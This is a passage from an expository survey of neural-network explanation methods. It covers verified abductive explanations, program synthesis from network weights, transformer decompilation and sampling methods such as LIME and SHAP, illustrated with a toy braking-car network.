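Each abductive explanation is also an if-then rule that is true of the network. The explanation {v} at (1,3) gives the rule "if the speed is 1, keep going", which holds in all ten states with that speed. If a set of these rules covers every state, it forms a program that agrees with the network everywhere, and each rule comes with a proof. Researchers who explain single decisions and those who synthesise programs could therefore arrive at the same program.

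Five of the rules for N use only one feature, because speeds 0 and 1 and distances 7, 8 and 9 each force it to keep going. These rules cover 32 of the 60 states. In each of the other 28, the only abductive explanation contains both features, so the state needs its own rule. The full program has 33 rules, which can be in any order because no two can conflict. Any two sets of values that force different decisions must give at least one feature different values.

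Listing only the 16 rules for braking and adding "otherwise, keep going" reduces the program to 17 lines. The counterexample-guided search found a one-line program for the same behaviour, which brakes if d is at most 2v − 4. The rule list is much longer because an abductive explanation can only fix features at particular values and cannot compare one feature with another, which is all that N does.

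A list of abductive explanations can quickly become much longer than an equivalent program. Suppose a policy brakes when at least 11 of 21 on-off sensors detect an obstacle. If exactly 11 detect one, the only abductive explanation consists of those 11 sensors, and there are 352,716 possible sets of 11. The list needs a separate rule for each set, while a program that can count needs one line. When the features are continuous, the list may have to be infinite, because a rule for a speed of exactly 3.27 does not apply at 3.28.

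An "otherwise" rule can also make a program much shorter without shortening its explanations. GlassGate has eight rules that block requests and a final rule that allows everything else. Explaining why it blocked a request takes only the two or three features that triggered one rule. Explaining why it allowed a request takes three to six features, because the explanation must show that none of the eight blocking rules applies.

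### Explanations as regions

Letting each rule cover a range of values can shorten the list. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from an abductive explanation and widens the set of values allowed for each feature as far as possible without changing the decision. At (5,1), widening the speed first gives "if v is at least 3 and d is at most 2, brake". Widening the distance first gives "if v is 5 and d is at most 6, brake". Both rules hold for N and neither can be widened further, so the result again depends on the order. Four such rules cover all the states where N brakes, which reduces the 17-line program to five lines.

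Ranges still treat each feature separately. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow any logical formula φ over the inputs, provided that every input that satisfies it gets the same class c:

$$\forall x \in D:\; \varphi(x) \rightarrow N(x) = c$$

For the toy car, "2v − d is at least 4" is such a formula for braking, and it covers every state where N brakes. This single rule replaces the whole list, but only because N is itself one weighted sum.

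They find these formulas with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. The solver starts from two statements: "the input is s" and "the network gives some class other than c". The network assigns s to class c, so these cannot both be true, and the solver can prove it. From the proof, it extracts a third statement, the interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, which here are the network's inputs. The interpolant therefore describes a region that contains s and in which the network always gives class c. The method needs one solver call rather than one per feature.

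Labbaf and colleagues tested it on classifiers, not policies. One network predicted the risk of a heart attack from 13 inputs, using 50 hidden neurons:

| Type of explanation | Inputs not fixed to one value | Terms in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Region from interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

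The regions let every input vary somewhat, but their formulas are much longer. Removing every unnecessary term cut the average from 51 terms to 6.4 and took about eight seconds per explanation. For a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, the average was 209 terms, and attempts to shorten the formulas for 50 images ran out of time after two hours. Most people would find an image easier to read than 209 inequalities about its pixels.

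For the heart-attack network, they also fixed all but two inputs at the patient's own values and plotted the region for those two. A doctor can use such a plot to see how the prediction depends on age and cholesterol together. The guarantee covers only patients who have the same values as this one for the other 11 inputs.

### When freed features take impossible values

The guarantee may also cover more inputs than necessary. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) object in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the standard definition makes the verifier consider every combination of values, including ones that never occur, such as an unmarried husband. The proof is still correct, but the explanation may have to cite extra features to rule out these cases. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, because the altered input that supports one may be impossible.

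Both problems arise for N at (3,5), where it keeps going. Distance 5 alone does not force this decision, because N brakes at (5,5), so the abductive explanation needs both features. Speed is a contrastive explanation, because changing it alone could make N brake. If, as before, the car never reaches the five states where N and P disagree, then (5,5) is ruled out. Distance 5 then does force N to keep going, and no possible change of speed would make it brake.

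Yu and colleagues respond by adding the constraints to the definition. With C(x) meaning that x is a possible input, a set X is now sufficient if

$$\forall x \in D:\; \Big(C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = s_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = N(s)$$

This is the original definition with a smaller declared domain, and the duality still holds. Every old abductive explanation provably contains a new one, so abductive explanations can get shorter. Every new contrastive explanation contains an old one, so those can get longer. For neural classifiers trained on census records to predict income, the smallest abductive explanations shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0, and the smallest contrastive ones grew from 1.4 to 2.2.

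Someone has to supply the constraints, and a wrong one can make the guarantee false for real inputs. Yu and colleagues extracted theirs from training records, as if-then rules that had no exceptions there. On average, each rule held for more than 99% of the records not used in the extraction. But a data set typically produced almost 2,000 rules, and the guarantee may fail for an input that breaks even one of them. Their software lists the few rules that an explanation depends on, so a person can check whether they make sense.

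Even correct constraints can produce explanations that cite features the classifier ignores. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that uses only feature f₁ and returns 1 when f₁ is 0. If the constraints require f₁ to be 0 whenever f₂ is 0, then "f₂ is 0" becomes a valid explanation. In another of their examples, the number of such superfluous explanations grows exponentially with the number of features. They propose keeping only the explanations that apply to the widest sets of possible inputs. This removes "f₂ is 0" because it covers only one of the two possible inputs that "f₁ is 0" covers.

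This remedy can also select the wrong feature. For example, the toy car could have a warning light that is on whenever d is at most 6, with the light's state given to N as a third input that N does not use. At distance 8, N keeps the car going at any speed. "The distance is 8" explains this, and so does "the light is off", because the light is off only when the distance is at least 7. The light's explanation covers more states, so the rule would select it over the one that names the input N actually uses. Avoiding this would require information about how the network works, beyond which outputs follow from which inputs.

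Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to let the freed features move only a little. A *distance-restricted* explanation considers only inputs within some distance ε of s:

$$\forall x \in D:\; \Big(\lVert x - s \rVert \le \epsilon \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = s_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = N(s)$$

Kolárik and colleagues report that researchers often use this version. It turns each query into a test of robustness, which asks whether a small change to the input can alter the decision, and many verifiers specialise in that. The drawback is that the explanation can change with ε. At (5,1), if each feature can move by at most ε, the results for N are:

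| ε | Abductive explanations at (5,1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set: N brakes whatever changes |
| 2 | {v} and {d} |
| 3 to 5 | {v} |
| 6 or more | {v, d} |

The claim that "the speed explains the braking" is true for an ε of 4 and false for an ε of 6, so it means little without a value for ε. Small changes can also be unrealistic. For example, slightly changing the pixels of a camera image can produce noise patterns that no camera would record.

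### Explaining a run of decisions

An investigator may want to know why the car kept going for eight steps in a row, and not only at the last one. Bassan and colleagues extended abductive explanations to runs of this kind. For a run with states s₁ to s_k and actions a₁ to a_k, they look for a set of features E_i to fix at each step i such that

$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\; \Big[\big(\forall i \le k,\; \forall j \in E_i:\; x_{i,j} = s_{i,j}\big) \wedge \big(\forall i < k:\; T(x_i, N(x_i), x_{i+1})\big)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\forall i \le k:\; N(x_i) = a_i\big)$$

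Here x_{i,j} is the value of feature j at step i.

T models the environment, and holds for two states when the network's action in the first can lead to the second. It excludes many impossible combinations of values, because a value at one step limits the values possible at the next.

Suppose the toy car's speed stays the same whenever it doesn't brake, and the car passes through (1,3), (1,2) and (1,1). If we explain the three decisions separately, we have to give the speed at each step, so the explanation contains three values. The model of the environment lets us give only the speed at the first step. That speed forces N to keep going, which keeps the speed at 1, which forces N to keep going again.

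Bassan and colleagues compared four ways to find such explanations. The *one-shot* method joins k copies of the network into one large network and explains that, which can make each query far slower. The *independent* method explains each step separately and joins the results. It is fast, and its explanations are valid, but they can be much longer than necessary because it ignores the links between steps.

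The *incremental* method applies the deletion algorithm one step at a time. It starts with every feature at every step fixed, then frees what it can at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. While it works on step i, the features left fixed at earlier steps guarantee the earlier actions, and everything after step i is still fixed, so no later action can change unless action i does. The verifier therefore only has to check action i, using one copy of the network.

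The *reversed* method uses the duality. It collects small contrastive explanations for each step, then works backwards to check whether earlier steps could lead to the altered values. Some altered values can occur without any other change, and others only if earlier features also change. The method discards those that no earlier change could produce. The smallest hitting set of the remaining contrastive explanations is a minimum explanation for the whole run.

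They tested the methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid chooses among four directions using eight features: its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle readings. In TurtleBot, a wheeled robot turns or drives forward using nine features: seven laser readings, and the angle and distance to the target. They explained 931 GridWorld runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to 8, and allowed three hours for each step in a run. Size is the average number of feature values cited over the whole run:

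| Goal and method | GridWorld: time | Size | Solved | TurtleBot: time | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one-shot | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal, independent | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum, one-shot | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum, independent | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
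| Minimum, incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum, reversed | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The independent method searches for the shortest explanation of each step, but the combined result is often not even minimal. Of the three methods that guarantee a minimum explanation for the whole run, only the reversed one usually finished. The times and sizes are averages over solved runs only, which makes the methods that solved fewer than a third of the runs look better than they are. If a minimal explanation is enough, the incremental method is a good compromise for GridWorld runs because it takes about a second.

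Some of these explanations are short enough for an investigator to check by hand. One GridWorld run had 64 feature values across eight steps, and five of them forced the whole path. Four were from the first step, and the fifth was a sensor reading from the sixth step.

The networks are very small, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two of 32 for TurtleBot, and the time per query can grow exponentially with network size. The environments are also easy to model. In the TurtleBot runs, every step except possibly the last was a 30-degree turn, which shifts each laser reading to the neighbouring sensor and leaves the distance to the target unchanged. Driving forward would be harder to model usefully because it changes the readings in ways that depend on the surroundings.

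Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that rank features by importance without proof. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features. For each run, both methods could choose as many features as the minimum explanation contained. On single decisions, LIME's features were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's were sufficient in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method chose sufficient features in more than 2.1% of cases.

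The test was strict because a choice that missed even one necessary feature counted as a failure. LIME and SHAP are also not designed to find sufficient sets. But people often read their rankings as lists of the inputs that caused a decision. An investigator who did so here would usually have named a set of readings that did not force the network's decision.

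## Reading the program out of the network's weights

Cooper and Amgoud's rule selects the warning light because it is based only on which outputs follow from which inputs. But the toy car's weights show that the light plays no part in any decision, because N multiplies the light's input by zero. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's weights, and the numbers that pass through it as it runs, to work out the procedure it carries out. Some want to write that procedure as a program.

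Their reason is that different procedures can produce the same behaviour. A table of N's decisions in the 60 states agrees with N everywhere, and a verifier could prove it, but nothing in the table corresponds to the sum 2v − d. A program derived from the network's computation should match how N decides as well as what it decides. An engineer should then be able to use the program to predict things the table doesn't show, such as what N would do at speed 6, or what would change if the engineer doubled the weight on the distance.

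N has only one neuron, so its program is in plain view. In a larger network, somebody has to find it.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. These read a list one item at a time and carry a *hidden state*, a short list of numbers, from each item to the next:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

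Here f updates the hidden state when item x_i arrives, and g computes the output y_i. The tasks were simple algorithms, such as adding two binary numbers, rather than policies. The method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), has four steps.

It first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, which usually look random even in a tiny network, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. The toy car brakes when 2v − d is at least 4, and it would brake in exactly the same states if the rule were "0.74v − 0.37d is at least 1.48". A recurrent network has many more such disguises. If its update is linear, h_i = Wh_{i−1} + Vx_i + b, then any invertible matrix A gives another network with the same behaviour:

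$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \qquad V' = AV, \qquad b' = Ab$$

provided that the output function undoes A before it uses the hidden state. Training begins with random weights and ends in one of these disguises at random. MIPS picks an A that keeps the parts of the hidden state as separate as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The third step replaces the hidden states with bits or whole numbers. When a network adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In other tasks, the states lie on a grid. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The functions f and g are now finite look-up tables. The last step searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas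 into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the extracted program used the familiar method of adding column by column and carrying. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), includes a proof, checked with the verification tool Dafny, that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network itself, which had only passed tests.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 from examples, but missed 13 of those that MIPS solved. Language models have since become far better at writing code, so this comparison now matters less than the 30 tasks that MIPS failed. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks on which a network reached 100% accuracy, so in all 30 cases a network had learned the task but MIPS could not extract a correct program. Some networks had hidden states so noisy that a few entries in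 the look-up table were wrong. Others stored continuous quantities, which a finite table cannot represent.

### Decompiling a transformer

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens such as words or characters. Its *attention heads* let each position collect information from earlier positions, weighting some more heavily than others. Its *MLPs*, small ordinary networks, transform the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its results to a running total.

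Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror these parts. They call it D-RASP, after RASP, a language that other researchers designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and has four main operations:

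| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | scores how relevant each earlier position is | attention head |
| aggregate | averages a variable over those positions, weighted by the scores | attention head |
| element-wise operation | applies a function at each position | MLP |
| project | turns a variable into scores for the next token | output layer |

An exact translation is possible because the running total after the first layer is a sum of separate contributions: the token, the position, what each head collected about either, and the MLP's output. Each contribution becomes a variable, and the translation describes how the next layer acts on it.

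The obstacle is *layer normalization*, which divides the numbers at each position by their own spread, so that every contribution affects the scale of the others. Huang and colleagues replace it with a linear version:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned weights. The new constant γ′ does not depend on x. If this replacement leaves the transformer's outputs unchanged, the D-RASP program provably gives the same output as the transformer for every input it can accept.

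The program is usually far too long to read, because every head creates a new version of each variable it uses. With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program. They put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They prune whole groups of lines first, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. Then they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "select the previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent character, both networks' programs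 shrink to the same three lines: work out what share of the string each character makes up, use the shares as scores, and predict the character with the highest score.

Another network copies a list in which no number repeats. Its program records, at each position, the number just before it. It then finds the position where the recorded number equals the current one, and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the program outputs 6, because 23 came just before it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, an *induction head*, in language models.

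Only the enormous program, before pruning, is guaranteed to match the network on every input. Huang and colleagues accept a short program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of random test inputs, so the three-line program's agreement with the network has only been tested. The three-line program is still better supported as an account of the network's mechanism than a program fitted to outputs, because each line is what remains of an identifiable part of the network after pruning removed the parts that made little difference.

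It also goes further than a *circuit*, which is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Somani, for example, proved his result about a circuit for closing quotation marks. A circuit usually applies only to inputs of one length and form, and identifying it does not by itself explain what each part computes.

### When there may be no program to find

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, since a simple general rule should apply at any length. They obtained such a network for eight of 11 algorithmic tasks and could decompile all eight. They could not decompile the networks that failed on longer inputs. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules such as "every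 bracket must close". Networks for 14 of these languages worked on longer inputs, but the method could decompile only nine of them. The other five depended on the original layer normalization.

The pattern was less consistent across ten networks per task, each trained from different random starting weights. On one copying task, all ten handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a majority-vote task, none reached the required accuracy on the longest inputs, yet two could be decompiled.

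They attribute most of the failures to the networks rather than the method, arguing that a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably never contained a short program. They acknowledge that a failed search can't establish this, because the method may miss a program that is there. In one useful check, they took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but not on long ones, and searched for programs that matched them on short inputs only. Three could then be decompiled and three still could not. So even the best available method can fail to extract a program from a network that does a simple task well.

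### Training the network to be readable

Ordinary training may leave no program to find, but researchers can change the training. In an ordinary transformer, several pieces of information can overlap in the same numbers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to keep these pieces separate. Each intermediate result is a single number with its own place in a list. An attention head can copy only one number from one position, and each small arithmetic module takes two numbers from the list and returns one.

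Training works by small adjustments, which an all-or-nothing choice between inputs does not allow. Each module therefore starts by reading a weighted blend of all the numbers in the list. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weight is spread. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, each module comes to put nearly all the weight on one number, in effect selecting it.

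To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each arithmetic module, they record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them. They then work backwards from the network's output, substituting in these descriptions until only the original inputs remain.

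One network had to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The extracted code contains the line

$$V_3 = (V_1 - 0.41)\times\big((V_0 - 0.41)\times 3.57\big) - 0.61$$

where V₀ is the current bit and V₁ the previous one, and it then adds V₃ to three other terms with weights such as −0.56 and 0.17. Nobody would recognise the rule in this. After algebra and rounding, it becomes

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

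which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked on five tasks that MIPS doesn't apply to, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so these figures overstate how often the method would work in general.

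They also showed that the same behaviour can come from different procedures. To find the larger of the last two numbers, their network normally takes the previous number and adds the difference if the current one is larger. When they removed the arithmetic modules and retrained the network, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly. Fitting a program only to inputs and outputs could not distinguish these two networks.

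The Discrete Transformer can't help investigators of last week's crash because that car used an ordinary network. An owner willing to train a new network might as well run the extracted program instead, as Verma and colleagues did with their program. Zhang and colleagues also concede that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

### Programs for the attention heads of language models

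Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, try to explain existing language models one attention head at a time. They record how a head distributes its weight over the words of simple children's stories. They give a summary of these patterns to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the pattern. Claude revises the function once after getting feedback on its best and worst predictions, and they keep the better version. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

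They compare a head's true pattern A with the predicted pattern Â by dividing the overlap by the combined total:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose that, for one word, a head puts 80% of its weight on the previous word and 20% on the first word of the sentence. A program that puts all the weight on the previous word scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%. A score in the sixties can therefore mean that the program captures only the head's main tendency.

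For each head, they also tried every program written for the other heads in the same model, and took the one that scored highest:

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | – | – |

These are averages over all heads. The main text and the appendix give different figures for the first two models. The main text reports improvements of 15 and 39 percentage points from switching to the best program, which are consistent with the lower figures. The fourth model, BERT, scored worse than the others. Its heads can give weight to later words as well as earlier ones, which makes their patterns harder to describe.

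The best program for a head was almost always one written for a different head (95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama). Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. The result also means that the language model seldom produced the best available description of a head from that head's own patterns.

A program that produces a pattern similar to a head's may not play the same part in the model, so they ran the models with programs in place of heads. Each program determines only which words to draw on, while the network's own weights still determine what information comes from those words. Replacing the 25% of heads with the best-matching programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. On six multiple-choice tests, the models did about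 as well as before with up to 30–40% of their heads replaced.

A second experiment makes these results much less impressive. Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead of replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than replacement did until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same scores up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. If a model works as well without a head, then the fact that it performs well with a program in that head's place is not evidence that the program is right.

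In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once they had replaced 5–10% of the heads, but a bad program can do more harm than no head at all, so it is easy to do better than these. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the first heads they replaced put most of their weight on the first word and contribute little. The heads that are easiest to describe therefore seem to be largely those that matter least, and the claim to have almost completely captured the role of up to 30–40% of heads is too strong.

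The method also doesn't read the weights. It fits a program to a component's behaviour, much as VIPER fits a tree to a whole policy. The program's only input is the text, while the real head takes in numbers that earlier layers computed.

### Decompiling a network that a language model wrote

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without training the network or running any code. One of its networks plays a miniature version of the game Breakout, in which a paddle returns a ball. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a note from the Alan Turing Institute, reproduced this result and then tried the reverse, reading a program out of a network's weights.

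The researchers gave a Breakout network written by Astra to two language models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate it into Python. The models had the network's 20,486 weights and layout, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run any part of the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced this, but another AI agent later checked and found no breach. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four.

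Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Over 1,000 games, both programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. In the network's first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and another four calculate where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle there, regardless of where the bricks are.

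This agreement on tested states is not a proof, but the evidence about the mechanism is unusually good because both readings match the description Astra gave of its design when it wrote the network. A trained network has no such description to check against. Both models still produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs when Goworek and colleagues withheld all information about the game, and both worked out that the inputs formed a ten-by-ten grid.

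The network also did not have to play well. The same two models decompiled Breakout networks by three other language models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the decompiled programs again matched their actions in every tested state, including their mistakes.

### Why trained networks are harder to read

The same language models did much worse with ordinarily trained policies. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT researchers had not used, and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights alone. Astra reliably recovered the layout. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it incorrectly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose a separate action to hit it. In another game, it never identified the spaceship as the source of the hazards that the player must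 dodge.

The layout is easy to recover because the first layer's weights connect directly to squares on the board. If nothing ever appears on a square during training, the weights for that square keep their small starting values. Plotting the size of these weights gives a rough map of the game that a person can read too. Later layers determine what the network does with this information, and Astra mostly failed to read them.

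Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on policies trained to play four Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Claude named three of the games, and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. Kundu also padded four simpler control policies to give them all the same number of inputs and outputs. In 47 of 56 runs, Claude named the well-known task that normally has that many inputs and outputs, which suggests that it was inferring the task from the network's shape.

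Claude repaired two failing policies by editing their weights. One, for driving a car up a hill, went from never succeeding to always succeeding. But Kundu found that both edited networks implement textbook controllers, so Claude may have relied more on knowing a good solution than on understanding the failing policy.

An experiment on image classifiers, not policies, separates these two kinds of knowledge. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed (2026) gave Claude the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. Claude found that the output weights fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the classes. Claude still did the arithmetic correctly and found the two groups in their new places, but its interpretations of class pairs were all wrong because it had taken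 the usual class order from memory.

Naming a game or a data set is also much easier than writing a program that makes the same decisions as the network. Even simulating a trained network from its weights is hard for a language model. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes language models trained specifically to do this for single-layer transformers. The language models had to do one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, while ordinary code did the steps in between. The main difficulty was combining the steps, not accessing the weights.

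A network like Astra's is easier to decompile because it began as a program. Astra decided on a strategy and then chose weights to carry it out. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are as large as 1,000, so its units are always fully on or fully off. Each of these units therefore represents one yes-or-no condition, and a reader can translate them one by one. In a Breakout network trained from reward, by contrast, nearly all the weights are in use, and a typical one has a size of 0.08.

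The toy car's program P could become a network in the same way, with one unit for "v is at least 3", another for "d is at most 4", and a third that brakes when both are on. But training rewards only good decisions, so it doesn't favor this arrangement. It could as easily produce twenty units that each respond to a mixture of speed and distance, with the decision depending on their sum. Then no single unit would correspond to any part of P, even if the network braked in exactly the same states.

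Huang and colleagues' transformers learned in the ordinary way, and many still contained a short program, but their tasks were ones that a few lines of code can solve. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task without such a solution. Its networks classified about 50% of the images correctly, compared with 82% for matching each image to the closest average picture of a digit, and 97% for a trained network. What the trained network had learned was evidently hard to state as rules. A policy that drives by camera also has to learn things of this kind, and a faithful program for it might be nearly as long as the list of its weights.

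## The case for explanations without proof

If a faithful program for a camera-driven policy is nearly as long as the list of its weights, nobody will learn much by reading it, even with a proof. Many researchers therefore settle for approximate explanations. They point out that the networks anyone has proved much about are small. Bassan and colleagues' largest network had two layers of 32 neurons, and Somani's main proof covers 1,280 prompts. The systems people most need to understand have billions of weights, accept almost any text or image, and are already in use. A doctor or accident investigator who has to deal with one this week can get an approximate explanation and test it further, but may never get a proof.

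Approximate methods can also scale better than verifiers. Most only have to run the model, and doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the time that takes, while a verifier's time can grow exponentially. Approximate methods can also report useful facts that have exceptions. An engineer studying N, the toy car's network, may want to know that the car nearly always keeps going at distance 5, even if a single exception makes it false that the car always does.

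### Explaining one decision by sampling

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. LIME alters the input s many times, runs the model on each altered version z, and looks for a simple function g that gives similar outputs. In its usual form, it minimises

$$\sum_{z} w_s(z)\,\big(N(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where w_s(z) is larger for versions closer to s, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The function g is normally a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

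Suppose LIME explains why N brakes at (3,2), using the nine states within one unit of it on each feature and counting them equally. With 1 for braking and 0 for keeping going, the best fit is

$$g = 0.56 + 0.50\,(v-3) - 0.17\,(d-2)$$

This makes a unit of speed three times as important as a unit of distance, although N weights it only twice as heavily. If we read values of at least 0.5 as "brake", g reproduces all nine decisions. But g is wrong in four of the 60 states, including (5,8), where it predicts braking and N keeps going. LIME does not reveal these errors because it fits g only to the states it tried.

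SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides credit among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. Let val(X) be the model's average output when the features in X keep their present values and the others vary. With F for the set of all features, feature i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{X \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|X|!\,(|F|-|X|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(X\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{val}(X)\big]$$

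or the average change in output from fixing feature i, over every order in which we could fix the features.

At (1,3), N keeps going. N brakes in 16 of the 60 states, so its average output is 0.27 if all states are equally likely. Fixing the speed at 1 lowers the average to 0, and fixing the distance at 3 raises it to 0.33. The speed therefore gets a score of −0.30 and the distance gets +0.03. The two add up to −0.27, the difference between N's output here and its average. But at speed 1, N keeps going at every distance, so the distance is irrelevant. Its score is nonzero only because, at other speeds, N brakes slightly more often than average when the car is three units from an obstacle.

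SHAP rests on a theorem that Shapley's way of dividing credit among features is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem doesn't establish which features could change the decision. The formula also runs over every subset of features, so with more than a few dozen features SHAP usually has to estimate the scores by sampling, which adds error.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, come closest to the abductive explanations that verifiers produce. An anchor is a set of features X that, held at their present values, *almost* force the decision:

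$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[N(x)=N(s)\;\big|\;x_i=s_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \ge \tau$$

The threshold τ is typically 0.95. The method samples from μ until it can conclude, with a chosen level of confidence, that an anchor meets the threshold, and it prefers anchors that apply to many inputs. If τ were 1 and μ gave every state in a finite domain a nonzero probability, X would be sufficient in the strict sense. No finite sample can confirm a τ of 1, so an anchor's guarantee is statistical, unlike the universal guarantee of an abductive explanation.

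At (3,5), the right decision is to keep going. The abductive explanation needs both features, but the distance alone gives this decision at every speed except the highest, or in 83% of cases. If the car reaches top speed in only 2% of the journeys that supply the samples, the figure rises to 98% and the distance becomes an anchor. "At distance 5, keep going" is then a good summary of how N usually drives, although it is wrong whenever the car is at top speed.

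### Tracing a language model through a replacement

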